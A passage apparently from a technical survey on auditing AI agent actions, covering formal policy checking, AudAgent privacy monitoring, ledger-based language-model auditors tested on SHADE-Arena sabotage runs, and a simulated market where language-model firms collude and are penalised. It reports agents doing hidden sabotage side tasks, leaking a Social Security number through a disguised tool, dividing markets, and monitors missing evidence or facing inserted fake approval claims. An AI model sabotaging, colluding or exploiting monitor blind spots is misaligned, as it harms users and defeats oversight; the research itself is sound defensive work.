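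An auditor who applied consortium 2 to earlier actions would flag permitted actions and could excuse violations. The hospital ran SURF's program without SURF's authorisation, which consortium 1 allowed but consortium 2 does not. If Amy had read the count before the hospital authorised her, she would have broken consortium 1 but not consortium 2. As with the retailer's refund cap, the auditor has to apply the rules in force when the agent acted.

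The formal definitions explain why the date matters for some criteria and not for others. Statements accumulate, so an action that is sourced now will stay sourced. Agreements can lapse, so an action that was based may no longer be. Esterhuyse and colleagues prove that if $c'$ is a later state than $c$, then

$$\text{permitted}(c,a) \land \text{based}(c',a) \implies \text{permitted}(c',a).$$

A permitted action passes the check as long as the agreement that permits it is in force. Once the organisations drop consortium 1, checking old actions against the current agreements would mark all of them as violations, so the auditor needs a dated history of the agreements.

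An auditor may also need a dated history of statements. If the hospital authorised a read the day after it happened, the read would count as sourced today even though it wasn't at the time. The prototype prevents this by letting an agent act only on statements it already holds. In a system without that control, the auditor would have to compare time stamps.

Because nobody can withdraw a statement, taking back a permission also requires changing the agreement. In an emergency, an administrator can empty the list of agreements, and no new action is then permitted until the organisations restore an agreement.

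### What the prototype showed

Esterhuyse and colleagues ran five scenarios with agents that followed fixed scripts. The program did not restrict the agents' actions, but it logged everything that happened, and a viewing tool displayed each action with its actor, payload, effects and the result of each criterion. The prototype reproduced Brane's existing functions and added some new ones. For example, the hospital could publish a rule that authorised trusted partners to process patient data if the patients had consented, instead of approving every request itself.

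This is good evidence that the design can express realistic data-sharing arrangements, but little evidence of how it would perform in use. The researchers judged the results themselves against a list of eleven desirable characteristics. They expect that finding a justification will be difficult in general, but they did not measure how much work it takes an agent.

The method's main strength is that its verdicts are repeatable and come with reasons. Two auditors who check the same payload against the same agreement must reach the same result, and the error label identifies the condition that failed. The researchers verified their theorems with Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the proofs leave open how to work out which facts follow from a set of rules. The prototype's interpreter does this, and a bug in it would give every auditor the same wrong verdict.

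Contradictory rules are another risk, since a payload combines rules from authors who may not know each other's work. The prototype's rule language, Slick, marks a fact as "unknown" when the rules contradict each other about it. An action is valid unless an error is *true*, so by these definitions an action whose error is unknown would pass. A cautious organisation would probably want a person to review such an action.

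JustAct can't express a duty to act by a deadline, such as HIPAA's 30-day limit for answering a patient's request. It also doesn't regulate how agents pass on statements. In one scenario, the hospital sends SURF a statement that names three patients. If SURF forwarded it to Dan, SURF would still count as well behaved, although a data-sharing audit ought to find this kind of disclosure. The auditor also has to see the names, so the organisations need to choose an auditor they all trust.

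The check also does not establish that the statements are true or that a program does what its name suggests. In the second scenario, a character called Bob supplies a program meant to select the patients who have consented. The hospital refuses to run this untrusted code, but SURF accepts the risk. If the program instead copied out every record, the read would still be authorised.

### From a privacy policy to a formal model

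The researchers wrote the Brane rules in Slick themselves, and they note that their version is more specific about how authorisations relate to tasks than the earlier prose description. Translating a rule means settling questions that the prose left open. Most organisations have their rules only in prose, so an auditor who wants a program to check actions against them needs a translation first.

Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025), in *AUDAGENT*, automate this step for privacy policies. Their tool, AudAgent, checks whether an AI agent handles a user's data as its provider's policy promises. It represents the policy as a set of entries with five parts:

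$$(d^{\text{col}},\; c^{\text{col}},\; c^{\text{pro}},\; c^{\text{dis}},\; c^{\text{ret}})$$

The policy specifies the type of data collected, the conditions for collecting it, the purposes of processing it, the third parties that may receive it and how long the provider may keep it. An agent complies if the policy permits the combination of these that the tool observes.

Four language models translate the policy independently, and the tool keeps the entries that at least three of them found. If each model is right with probability $\alpha$ and their errors are independent, then an entry that $m$ out of $M$ models found is correct with probability

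$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^{2m-M}\right)^{-1}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.8$ and three votes out of four, this gives about 0.94. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that independence is an idealisation, since the models may share training data. If all four misread an ambiguous clause in the same way, they will vote unanimously for the wrong answer.

While the agent runs, a program on the user's computer looks for sensitive data in its messages and tool calls. A hierarchy of terms connects what it finds to the wording of the policy, so that an email address counts as "contact information". A small state machine for each type of data follows it from collection through use to disclosure. Suppose the policy allows an agent to collect email addresses directly from the user, use them for the task and pass them to Google Workspace within 30 days. If the agent sends an address to Google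 Workspace on the first day, the state machine reaches an accepting state. If the agent sends it to a different service, the state machine has no permitted transition, and the tool reports a violation.

The developers built AudAgent to run while the agent is acting, because a user who reads a log afterwards can no longer intervene. It also has a mode that blocks actions that break the rules. But the state machines need only a sequence of labelled events, so an auditor could run the same check on a stored trajectory that includes the contents, recipients and times of the messages.

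### How well the translation and the detection worked

In the first test, a user asked an agent built on Claude to complete a friend's contact details. Anthropic's privacy policy applied, as did the user's rule against disclosing certain personal email addresses to outside tools. The agent put one of these addresses in a web search, and AudAgent flagged the disclosure.

The second test used US Social Security numbers, which none of the four providers' policies explicitly protected. Agents built on Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek all refused to enter a number in a web search tool. When the researchers disguised the search tool as one for saving files, only the GPT-4o agent still refused. The DeepSeek agent warned the user and asked for confirmation, and the Claude and Gemini agents entered the number. AudAgent blocked the disclosure for all four agents. It used a built-in rule written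 by its developers, so this result is not evidence of the quality of the translated policies.

The researchers used the F1 score to compare each model's translations with the result of the vote. This score combines precision (the share of reported items that are correct) and recall (the share of correct items that the model reported), and a perfect score is 1. The models averaged between 0.82 and 0.98 across four policies. These scores measure agreement among the models, because their own vote served as the answer key.

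The vote can also discard a correct entry. Only DeepSeek's output included "Temporary Chat Data", a category in the retention section of OpenAI's policy. The threshold was three votes, so the final model omits it.

The tool also loses detail by reducing every purpose to "relevant" or "irrelevant" to the task. OpenAI's policy lists several purposes for using location data, including account security and more accurate answers, and the tool translates them all as "relevant". An auditor could not use that translation to check a promise to use location data *only* for security. Some passages are too vague to translate, such as the list of factors OpenAI considers when deciding how long to keep data.

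Even with a perfect translation of the rules, a program gives the wrong verdict if it gets the facts wrong. The researchers tested how well AudAgent recognises sensitive data on 100 examples from each of two public datasets.

| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Presidio-research | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

On the second dataset, the tool missed almost half of the sensitive items, so a verdict of "complies" may only mean that it failed to detect the data. It measures retention by how long a piece of data keeps reappearing in the agent's activity, which would not reveal a copy that stayed on a provider's server.

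### Inferring actions that nobody recorded

Sometimes the action itself is missing from what a monitor observes. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, asked whether a monitor could work out unobserved actions from those it observed. In their example, three robots move between offices, and a rule forbids entering an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover only some of the corridors.

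At the start, robot 1 is in office A, robot 2 in D and robot 3 in E. All three move, but the monitor observes only robot 1 going from A to B. At the next step it observes robot 3 leaving A. A monitor that checked only observed actions would miss two violations. Robot 3 must have gone from E to A in the first step. Robot 1 occupied A when that step began, so robot 3 broke the rule. Criado and Such call this an *identified* violation. Robot 2 could have gone only to A or E, and both were occupied, so it must have broken the rule too. This is a *discovered* violation, because the monitor can infer that a breach happened but not which action caused it.

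In simulations with up to 500 offices and 250 robots, inference helped most when the cameras covered some of the corridors but not nearly all. The table shows the percentage of violations each method detected.

| Corridors with cameras | Observed actions only | With inference: identified | With inference: discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 | 9 |
| 40% | 31 | 40 | 12 |
| 60% | 55 | 71 | 10 |
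| 80% | 78 | 91 | 4 |

With cameras in 40 per cent of corridors, inference raised the total from 31 to 52 per cent. These figures come from a fast approximate method. An exhaustive search considers every combination of actions that fits the observations, but the computation it needs grows too quickly for large systems.

An inferred action is weaker evidence than a recorded one because it depends on the monitor having a complete list of what each agent could have done. In the example, every robot has to move at every step. Robot 2 might have done nothing wrong if it could have stayed in D, or if the map were missing a corridor. The method also assumes that only the agents' actions change the world. When the monitor discovers a violation, it may enter the wrong action. In the example, it entered a move to E when robot 2 had gone to A.

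These assumptions are much harder to defend for an agent with web access than for a robot in a corridor. Suppose Amy's report contained the patient count but the hospital had no record of her reading it. An auditor might infer an unauthorised read, but a colleague could have told her the number. Before reporting a violation, the auditor would have to rule out that explanation or find a record of the read.

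## Stored agent runs checked against new rules: language models as auditors

Someone has to translate each rule into formal terms before a formal rule checker can apply it. Organisations also often write a rule only after the actions they want to check. Suppose the retailer discovers in October that one of its agents emailed a refund confirmation to an address the customer had never given. It adopts a rule against this and wants to know how often it happened in September. A language model can apply a rule written in plain English, so the retailer could give a model the new rule and every stored run. But the model would have to reread all the runs whenever the retailer adopted another rule.

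Nagarajan and colleagues tested a cheaper method in which one model, the writer, reads each run once and produces a short factual record called a ledger, without seeing any policy. Later, a second model, the reader, receives the ledger and one policy, and decides whether the run violated that policy without seeing the run.

Whether an action was a breach depends on the rules in force when it was taken, so an action that matches a new rule wasn't necessarily a breach. Nagarajan and colleagues call every match a violation. This is harmless in an experiment, but an audit report would have to distinguish matches from breaches.

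Researchers had already tried language models on simpler versions of this task. *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which three models checked 80 generated stories about a family against ten house rules. The best model, ChatGPT-4, agreed with human verdicts 86 per cent of the time, but it missed 51 per cent of the violations that humans found. The researchers counted its answer "cannot be determined" as "no violation".

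### Two forms of ledger

The *structured* ledger has seven fixed sections:

- the user's request and a summary of what the agent did
- relevant facts about the environment
- the actions that changed something, in order, with their targets and results
- a comparison of the identifiers used in those actions with the ones established earlier in the run
- a mapping from the people or things the user asked about to the ones the agent acted on
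- a count of operations
- the user's explicit constraints

The *narrative* ledger is a chronological prose account of every action, including its targets, amounts and outcomes. Its intended length is about 1,100 tokens. For both forms, the writer is prompted to record facts and make no judgements, because the reader might otherwise copy a verdict that the writer had reached before the policy existed.

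The writer and the reader were both Gemma-4-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, used without extra training. For each policy, the reader returned a suspicion score from 1 to 10 and a yes-or-no verdict, with no option to answer "undecidable". If a ledger omits the recipient of an email, the reader must still give a verdict, and it may well answer "does not violate" because the ledger contains no evidence of a violation.

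### The runs, the policies and the answer key

The 900 runs came from three existing tests of AI agents, with 300 from each.

| Source | Tasks | Median length of a run |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | Work with email, files, bookings and payments. In half the runs the agent also completed a hidden side task | 27,800 tokens |
| τ-bench | Customer service for an airline and a shop | 3,600 tokens |
| τ²-bench | Customer service for a telephone company, where the customer can also use tools | 3,700 tokens |

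Nagarajan and colleagues wrote four kinds of policy for these runs:

- **Atomic** policies forbid one completed action, such as a purchase, and most of them name the software tools that carry it out.
- **Paraphrased** policies forbid the same actions in ordinary language, without tool names.
- **Compositional** policies depend on several facts together. The rule against emailing an address that the user never mentioned is one of these, because the reader has to compare the recipients with the user's messages.
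- **Contrastive** policies come in pairs that differ by a small edit. For example, one version sets a purchase limit a cent above the amount the agent spent and the other sets it a cent below. A reader that ignores the wording and reacts to how suspicious the run looks can't get both right.

The first three kinds make up eight policy sets, because there were no compositional policies for τ²-bench.

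Scripts computed the correct answers from the tool results. For an atomic policy, the script looked for a successful call to a forbidden tool. For the email rule, it compared every address in the recipient, cc and bcc fields with the addresses in the user's messages. The answer key therefore doesn't depend on any model's judgment, unlike the vote that served as the key for AudAgent's translations. But the main results cover only rules that a script can check. A firm that already had the right script wouldn't need the reader, which is useful because it saves writing a script for every new rule.

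These scripts were hard to write correctly. An early script for a τ-bench rule on payments above $100 added up catalogue prices instead of what the customer paid. Another, for a rule about reservations the user had not named, counted a reservation as named only if the user gave its six-character booking code, although users usually described the trip. The researchers corrected the payment script and one other, and dropped two policies because their wording was ambiguous.

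### How accurate the readers were

The table gives the average AUC for each policy set. An asterisk marks the four sets on which the ledger reader was significantly more accurate than the same 12B model rereading the run. The researchers detected no difference between the two methods on the other four.

| Policy set | 12B, narrative ledger | 12B, full run | 31B, full run | 12B, rule-based extraction |
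|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, atomic | .882 | .881 | .923 | .802 |
| SHADE-Arena, paraphrased | .891 | .836 | .898 | .800 |
| SHADE-Arena, compositional | .777* | .706 | .713 | .624 |
| τ-bench, atomic | .938* | .830 | .929 | .963 |
| τ-bench, paraphrased | .920* | .769 | .829 | .932 |
| τ-bench, compositional | .825 | .823 | .905 | .496 |
| τ²-bench, atomic | .979 | .971 | .992 | .994 |
| τ²-bench, paraphrased | .966* | .816 | .969 | .980 |

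Part of the reason a model does better with a summary than with the full run is that the 12B model struggled to find the relevant action in a full run when the policy didn't name the tool. When the researchers removed the tool names on τ²-bench, its AUC fell from .971 to .816, while the ledger reader's barely changed. In another test, they made the 12B model list the relevant actions in the full run before deciding. Once they excluded the checks that hit the output limit, they could no longer detect a difference between it and the ledger reader. This suggests that the ledger helps mainly by listing the actions for the reader. Rereading the full run can achieve that too, but the model has to repeat the work for every policy.

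The ledger reader's lead over the 31B model on SHADE-Arena's compositional policies comes mostly from the rule about unmentioned email recipients. On that rule, the ledger reader scored .840 and the 31B model .630. On the other three policies, the ledger reader averaged about .757 and the 31B model about .741.

The larger model did better on SHADE-Arena's atomic policies and on τ-bench's compositional ones, which require counting orders and adding up amounts. Its low score on τ-bench's paraphrased policies is partly due to one rule about cancelled orders, for which it gave every run the lowest suspicion score.

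Rule-based extraction replaces the writer with a script that lists each tool call with any addresses, amounts, dates and account numbers it finds. The 12B reader then checks this list. This method had the highest scores for single actions on τ-bench and τ²-bench, and it was the cheapest there. But the list leaves out the user's messages, and on τ-bench's compositional policies the reader did no better than guessing. The τ-bench comparison favours extraction because, for half of the runs, the script had access to details of each tool call that the writer and the rereading models did not see. SHADE-Arena's logs contain no such details, and extraction did worse than the narrative ledger there.

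The narrative ledger beat the structured one on seven of the eight sets. To find out why, the researchers looked at 611 successful actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file. The narrative ledger kept that detail next to the action 71 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the structured ledger. One structured ledger condensed ten purchases into a single line and omitted the amount that a spending rule depended on.

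The contrastive pairs tested whether readers follow the wording of a policy. When an edit reversed the correct verdict, the ledger reader got both versions right for 88 per cent of 50 pairs, compared with 60 per cent for the 12B model rereading the run and 92 per cent for the 31B model. When an edit should have made no difference, the ledger reader got both versions right for 74 per cent of pairs and the 12B model for 86 per cent. The ledger reader handled verdict-changing edits correctly more often than the 12B model did, but irrelevant edits also seemed to affect it more.

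### When a ledger saves money

Let $W$ be the number of tokens it takes to write a ledger, $r_L$ the number for one check of the ledger, and $r_T$ the number for one check of the full run. Checking $k$ policies separately costs

$$C_{\text{ledger}}(k) = W + k\,r_L, \qquad C_{\text{reread}}(k) = k\,r_T,$$

so the ledger is cheaper once

$$k > \frac{W}{r_T - r_L}.$$

For a SHADE-Arena run, $W$ is about 32,000, $r_L$ about 2,100 and $r_T$ about 30,000. The threshold is 32,000 / 27,900, or about 1.15, so by the second check the ledger has saved more than it took to build.

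| Policies checked | With a ledger | Rereading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34,100 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
| 2 | 36,200 tokens | 60,000 tokens |
| 8 | 48,800 tokens | 240,000 tokens |

With eight policies, using the ledger reduces processing by a factor of about five. As the number of policies grows, writing the ledger accounts for a smaller share of the total, and the factor approaches 30,000 / 2,100, or about 14.

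A ledger saves less when runs are short. On τ-bench, seven checks use about half as many tokens with a ledger as without one, and on τ²-bench the ledger saves tokens only from the third check onward. The calculation counts every token equally, although providers usually charge more for tokens a model generates than for tokens it reads. If generated tokens cost four times as much, the saving for five checks on τ²-bench falls from 30 per cent to about 7 per cent.

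The ledger also loses its advantage if the auditor knows all the rules from the start and can put them in one prompt. In a test with ten policies on a separate set of calendar runs, rereading used 51,000 tokens per run and reached an AUC of .760, while a structured ledger used 48,000 and reached .765. A ledger is therefore most useful to an organisation that expects to keep adding rules.

### Evidence that ledgers leave out

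Nagarajan and colleagues also tested 159 runs in which agents operated a computer, using one fixed policy that described the kinds of sabotage in the benchmark. The 12B model reached an AUC of .896 when it reread the runs but only .770 with narrative ledgers. Most of the text in these runs was file contents and command outputs, and the ledgers left out evidence from them. Of 20 violations that the model caught by rereading but missed with structured ledgers, eight were missed because the ledger lacked the evidence, six because the model overlooked evidence that was there, and six for various other reasons. Adding the agent's state-changing actions to the structured ledger raised its AUC from .743 to .855, but each check then used 14,900 tokens, nearly as many as the 16,800 for the full run.

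Ledgers did even worse on rules about what a message said. One policy forbade sending someone's private information to anybody else, and another forbade transactions or data sharing that the user had not requested. The ledger reader averaged .559 on these two policies, close to guessing. On the privacy rule, it gave 36 of the 43 violations the lowest suspicion score. Rereading was better but still poor, at .685 for the 12B model and .646 for the 31B model. No script could label these cases, so two Claude models did, and one of the researchers settled the disagreements. These labels are therefore less certain than those for the other policies.

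Third, ledgers often failed to record who had acted. In τ²-bench both the customer and the agent can turn on roaming, but the rule forbade only the agent from doing so. In 14 compliant runs, the narrative ledger recorded that roaming had been turned on but didn't make clear that the customer had done it. The reader wrongly flagged 12 of these runs under the atomic version of the rule, and none of the other 247 compliant runs. The 31B model, which read the full runs, flagged none of the 14.

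If the writer omits a fact, every later check of that ledger will miss it, so Nagarajan and colleagues advise organisations to keep the original runs. They did not test agents that deliberately try to make the writer leave something out. In a separate test of sabotage detection, they inserted remarks into the runs, such as a claim that the user had approved the action, and found no significant change in detection. However, most of the auditors had done little better than guessing on the unaltered runs, so this result gives little reassurance.

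### From a suspicion score to a verdict

To turn suspicion scores into verdicts, Nagarajan and colleagues used half of the runs to choose a threshold for each policy, allowing at most 10 per cent false positives. They then tested the thresholds on the other half. The table shows the results for SHADE-Arena.

| Reader | Atomic: violations caught | Atomic: false positives | Compositional: violations caught | Compositional: false positives |
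|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12B, narrative ledger | 78% | 1.3% | 60% | 4.9% |
| 12B, full run | 54% | 2.7% | 6% | 1.6% |
| 31B, full run | 84% | 1.5% | 45% | 3.0% |

With an AUC near .78 on the compositional policies, the ledger reader missed two violations in five. Suppose the retailer checks 1,000 runs, of which 20 violate such a policy. At the same error rates, the reader would catch 12 violations, miss 8 and flag 48 compliant runs, so four out of five flags would be wrong. The reader can still be useful, because a person would have to examine only 60 runs instead of 1,000 to find those 12 violations. But it is not accurate enough to establish that a particular agent broke a rule, and its results cannot support a claim that all the unflagged runs complied.

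The retailer has no labelled runs for choosing a threshold. It could rely on the reader's yes-or-no verdicts instead, but these can be very inaccurate. For the rule about unmentioned recipients, SHADE-Arena had 93 violating runs and 207 compliant ones. The 12B model, reading full runs, missed 6 violations but flagged 198 of the compliant runs. The 31B model missed 69 violations, and the ledger reader missed 20.

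Some of the error came from the original scoring instructions, which reserved the highest scores for a "clear covert violation", so an open breach might get a lower one. When the researchers asked only how confident the reader was that the run had violated the policy, the ledger reader's AUC on SHADE-Arena's compositional policies rose from .777 to .857. The 12B and 31B models reading full runs improved to .760 and .758.

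In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a similar tendency to over-report. They trained a model to pose as a customer and look for policy violations by a flight-booking agent. Programs checked 16 of the agent's 20 policies, and a language model helped judge the four that needed interpretation, such as whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a booking. On 207 cases under those four policies, the judge reported violations in 77 per cent, while human reviewers found them in 20 per cent. The judge missed 4 violations and raised 121 false alarms. The researchers then rescored all their results with fixed rules.

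An experiment that reported only the share of violations caught would make that judge look excellent. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows how misleading this can be. He inserted errors into correct runs of a simulated support desk, so each faulty run had a clean counterpart. He then compared how often a judge flagged the two:

$$D = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{faulty run}) - P(\text{flag} \mid \text{its clean counterpart})$$

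One judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, was given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of error left the reply unchanged, so the judge received the same text for the faulty run and the clean one. It flagged 34 to 76 per cent of the runs with these errors, but it flagged the clean runs just as often, so $D$ was zero.

When the judge saw every step but had to assess only the reply, $D$ rose to .69 for these errors. When it was instructed to check each step, $D$ reached 1, a perfect result. The comparison suggests that an auditor agent needs both to see the steps and to have instructions to check them. Auditors shouldn't expect a perfect result on real runs, which are much messier than a scripted support desk.

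These experiments don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do, because Nagarajan and colleagues tested readers with at most 31 billion parameters. They used two much more capable models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to label runs for the two policies about message content. Both models read the full runs, and they agreed on 290 of 300 for one policy and 287 for the other. This agreement is encouraging, but models from the same developer may make the same mistakes, and the researchers did not compare the models' verdicts with the scripted answer key.

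### Can models tell which rules they can check?

Ledger readers did well on recorded actions and poorly on message content, so an auditor would want to sort the rules before choosing a method. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether language models can do this sorting by asking them whether a fixed procedure could settle a condition from stated facts or whether it needed judgement.

Like some HIPAA rules, a duty to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days combines a deadline that a program can check with a materiality condition that needs judgement. If a model wrongly classes materiality as checkable, a program may approve every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and nobody will notice. Rhodes calls this error *over-claiming*. The opposite error, *under-claiming*, wastes money by using a model to compare two dates.

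Rhodes collected 832 conditions from six sources. Two sources were controls, one containing instructions that a program can verify and the other containing questions about the quality of open-ended answers. The others were the EU AI Act, guidance from FINRA (which oversees US brokers), the rules of a deployed credit agent, and a synthetic set with known answers. Four models labelled every condition, producing about 22,000 labels across several versions of the labelling instructions and reworded conditions.

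He measured agreement between pairs of models with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of conditions on which two models agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If each model calls half of the conditions checkable, they will agree on about half by chance, so agreement on 60 per cent gives a kappa of only 0.2.

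Kappa was 0.92 to 0.99 on the controls. It fell to 0.20 to 0.50 on the 231 conditions from the AI Act and FINRA, where the models made different kinds of error.

| Model | Regulations: over-claiming | Regulations: under-claiming | Credit agent's rules: over-claiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |

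GPT-4o was the most cautious model on the regulations but the least cautious on the credit agent's rules, so a firm that chose it for its caution on the regulations would have made a poor choice for the agent's rules. Rhodes suggests that the agent's rules look mechanical because they name data fields, such as `customer_consent_logged`. But the agent fills in that field itself, so the entry cannot prove that the customer consented, just as the agent's log could not prove approval in the email case.

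More detailed instructions made the models agree more often but did not make them reliable. When given a decision procedure and worked examples, all four models agreed on 71 regulatory conditions they had previously disagreed about. Their shared answer was right for 58 per cent of these, while always answering "checkable" would have been right for 75 per cent.

Accepting a condition as checkable only when all four models classify it as checkable works better, at least on the regulations. There, this method selected 33 conditions, of which 97 per cent were checkable, but it found only a fifth of all the checkable conditions. On the credit agent's rules, where the models tended to wrongly classify the same conditions as checkable, 7 of the 41 conditions it selected were not checkable.

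Rhodes therefore added a test of the check itself. A model writes the check, and the system accepts it only if it relies on fields that the agent cannot write, its result changes when those fields change, and its result stays the same when the record is reworded. The system accepted checks for 20 of the 73 conditions from the credit agent's rules, and 3 of those checks were wrong. This makes it 85 per cent correct, compared with 83 per cent for unanimous agreement, but it covers about half as many conditions. Rhodes acknowledges that this fell short of his target. A check can also pass while covering only part of a condition, as happened with a three-clause obligation.

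The evidence has other weaknesses. A language model supplied the answer key for the regulations, and the over-claiming rates for the credit agent rest on only 24 conditions. When one person sorted 53 whole FINRA rules, agreement between the models was again low (kappa between 0.34 and 0.48), but this time every model leaned towards under-claiming. The panel also included older models such as GPT-4o. Rhodes later added a 14-billion-parameter model trained to reason before answering, which over-claimed on 92 per cent of the credit agent's judgement conditions, but he did not test a frontier reasoning model.

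Rhodes was mainly concerned with systems that must sort conditions while an agent is working, when nobody can review each decision. A retrospective auditor usually has more time and a fixed list of rules. It is safer for the retailer to have a person sort the conditions once, before the audit starts, and record which ones a program will check and which need judgement.

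## A simulated market: audits that lead to penalties

An audit can change what agents do next if they know in advance that its findings lead to penalties. The January 2026 *Institutional AI* experiment tested this with language models running competing firms. A program reviewed past rounds and penalised firms that appeared to have divided the market between them.

### Two firms, two products

In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and their combined output determines the price. The experiment has two firms and two products, A and B. The price of each product is

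$$P = \alpha - \frac{Q}{\beta}$$

where $Q$ is the firms' total output of that product. The set-up copies a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, who used $\alpha = 100$ and $\beta = 2$ and let each firm make at most 100 units a round. In the case where they found near-complete market division, firm 1 pays $40 to make a unit of A and $50 to make a unit of B, and firm 2 has the opposite costs.

With these numbers, competing firms would each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other. This is the *Cournot–Nash equilibrium*, in which neither firm can earn more by changing only its own output. Both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If firm 1 makes only A and firm 2 makes only B, each can sell 60 units at $70 and earn $1,800. Firm 1 could earn another $200 in a single round by also selling 20 units of B, but the threat that firm 2 will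 retaliate in the next round can keep the division in place.

The agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit but none to collude, and they could not send each other messages. They saw up to 30 rounds of prices, quantities, profits and market shares, and they kept notes on their plans.

### A rule with an "or else"

The researchers wrote their rules in ABDICO, which extends a grammar that Crawford and Ostrom proposed in 1995 for describing human institutions. Each letter stands for one part of a rule: attribute, object, deontic, aim, condition and "or else".

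| Part | Question | Entry in the market rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Who? | Any firm in the market |
| Deontic | Must, may or must not? | Must |
| Aim | Do what? | Choose quantities independently |
| Object | Applied to what? | The firm's output of each product |
| Condition | When? | The detector finds evidence of collusion in public market data |
| Or else | With what consequence? | The firm moves from "active" to "warning" |

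A companion theory paper, also called *Institutional AI*, explains why penalties matter. If breaking a rule carries no penalty, as is usually the case with an instruction in a prompt, compliance depends on whether the agent is disposed to follow the rule. A penalty gives even an agent that pursues only profit a reason to comply.

The rule requires firms to choose independently, but the detector looks for market patterns that can arise without coordination. A firm might concentrate on A because A is cheaper for it to make. The researchers set the thresholds to keep false positives low, but they had no separate evidence of whether two firms had coordinated, and they report no false positive rate. A case therefore establishes only that a pattern crossed a threshold, not that the firms colluded, let alone that they broke competition law.

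The penalties form a *governance graph*, a map of the standings a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. Formally, it contains a function

$$\delta : \text{standings} \times \text{signals} \to \text{standings}$$

so that, for example, an active firm with evidence of collusion against it moves to "warning".

| Standing | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Active | None |
| Warning | A public notice, with no cost |
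| Fined | A fine of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, and at least $200 |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds |
| Credited | A short recovery period before the firm returns to "active" |

A firm earns a credit after two consecutive rounds of improved market structure, and it can use the credit to lower its fine by one level. Warnings and suspensions also expire.

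### One case from start to finish

Before the first round, the system publishes a *manifest*, a machine-readable file with the graph, the penalties and the procedure for applying them. Suppose firm 1 then makes only A and firm 2 only B for several rounds.

The simulated market records every quantity, price and market share. The firms cannot bypass the market or edit its data, so the auditor has an independent and complete record. In the email case, the firm needed a separate gateway to get such a record.

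A detector called the Oracle checks this history for four patterns: firms changing output in the same direction at once, firms' quantities staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specialising in one product. The Oracle is a program with fixed thresholds, not a language model. In this example it finds the last two patterns and opens a case labelled "probable violation" that cites the rule, `P2_independent_decision`, and the evidence.

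A procedure in the manifest then selects a change in the firm's standing from "active" to "warning". The Controller, a second program, checks that the manifest allows this change, that the firm's current standing permits it and that any waiting period has ended. The Controller can apply only penalties that the manifest defines. It applies the warning and writes the case, the evidence, the change of standing and a hash of the manifest to an append-only log. It also logs any changes it refuses. Anyone with the manifest and the log can later check whether each penalty followed from the published rules.

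Finally, both firms receive a notice in their prompts. In round 5 of one run, the notices informed Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash that they were under review until round 11. The notice to firm 2 advised it to diversify across products and said that one more clean round would bring relief. It offered no way to contest the case, so a firm with an innocent explanation could only change its output and wait.

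The Oracle judges rounds that the firms have already played. It runs after they propose their next quantities and before the market clears, but it does not rewrite those proposals. Only a suspension overrides a firm's proposal, by forcing its output to zero. Across 90 runs, the Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and only 12 suspensions. It refused 244 requests for suspension because the suspected coordination had not lasted long enough. During a suspension, the other firm has both products to itself, which makes the market more concentrated, so suspensions are unlikely to explain the fall in concentration described below. That fall must come mainly from firms responding to penalties and to the prospect of more.

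### How large a penalty has to be

The researchers give a condition under which collusion should not pay:

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the evidence leads to a penalty, $S$ is the expected loss if it does, and $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from collusion in one round. In the example, $\Delta\pi$ is $1,800 − $1,444 = $356. A single 35 per cent fine would be $630, so it would deter a firm only if the probability of being fined were at least 56 per cent. A fine of the whole $1,800 would deter a firm only if that probability were at least about 20 per cent.

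This calculation compares the penalty with one round's gain, but a firm may collude for several rounds before it pays anything. After five rounds it would have gained about $1,780, and a 35 per cent fine in the sixth would leave it well ahead unless it expected more fines to follow. In the runs with penalties, the first one took effect in about round 5 on average, and the first step on the ladder is a warning with no fine. The penalty therefore needs to be larger when detection takes longer.

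### Did the penalties reduce collusion?

The experiment compared three conditions. In the *ungoverned* condition, the firms had no rules about competition. In the *constitutional* condition, their prompts prohibited collusion, market division and output restriction, and warned that someone might monitor the firms, but breaking these rules led to no penalty. (This is unrelated to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method.) The *institutional* condition used the Oracle, the Controller and the notices.

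Two measures of market structure determined the results. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) measures how far one firm dominates a product, and the coefficient of variation (CV) measures how unevenly a firm spreads its output across products:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2, \qquad \text{CV}_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}$$

where $s_i$ is firm $i$'s share of a product's sales, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of its output across the two products. The researchers then calculated how far each measure exceeded its level under competition:

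$$\text{excess} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{Nash}}{\text{Nash}}$$

With the costs above, complete division raises the HHI from 0.54 to 1, an excess of 0.86, and the CV from 0.27 to 1, an excess of 2.67. The researchers sorted runs into tiers from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). An HHI excess above 0.80 or a CV excess above 1.50 is enough to place a run in Tier 4, and complete division exceeds both thresholds.

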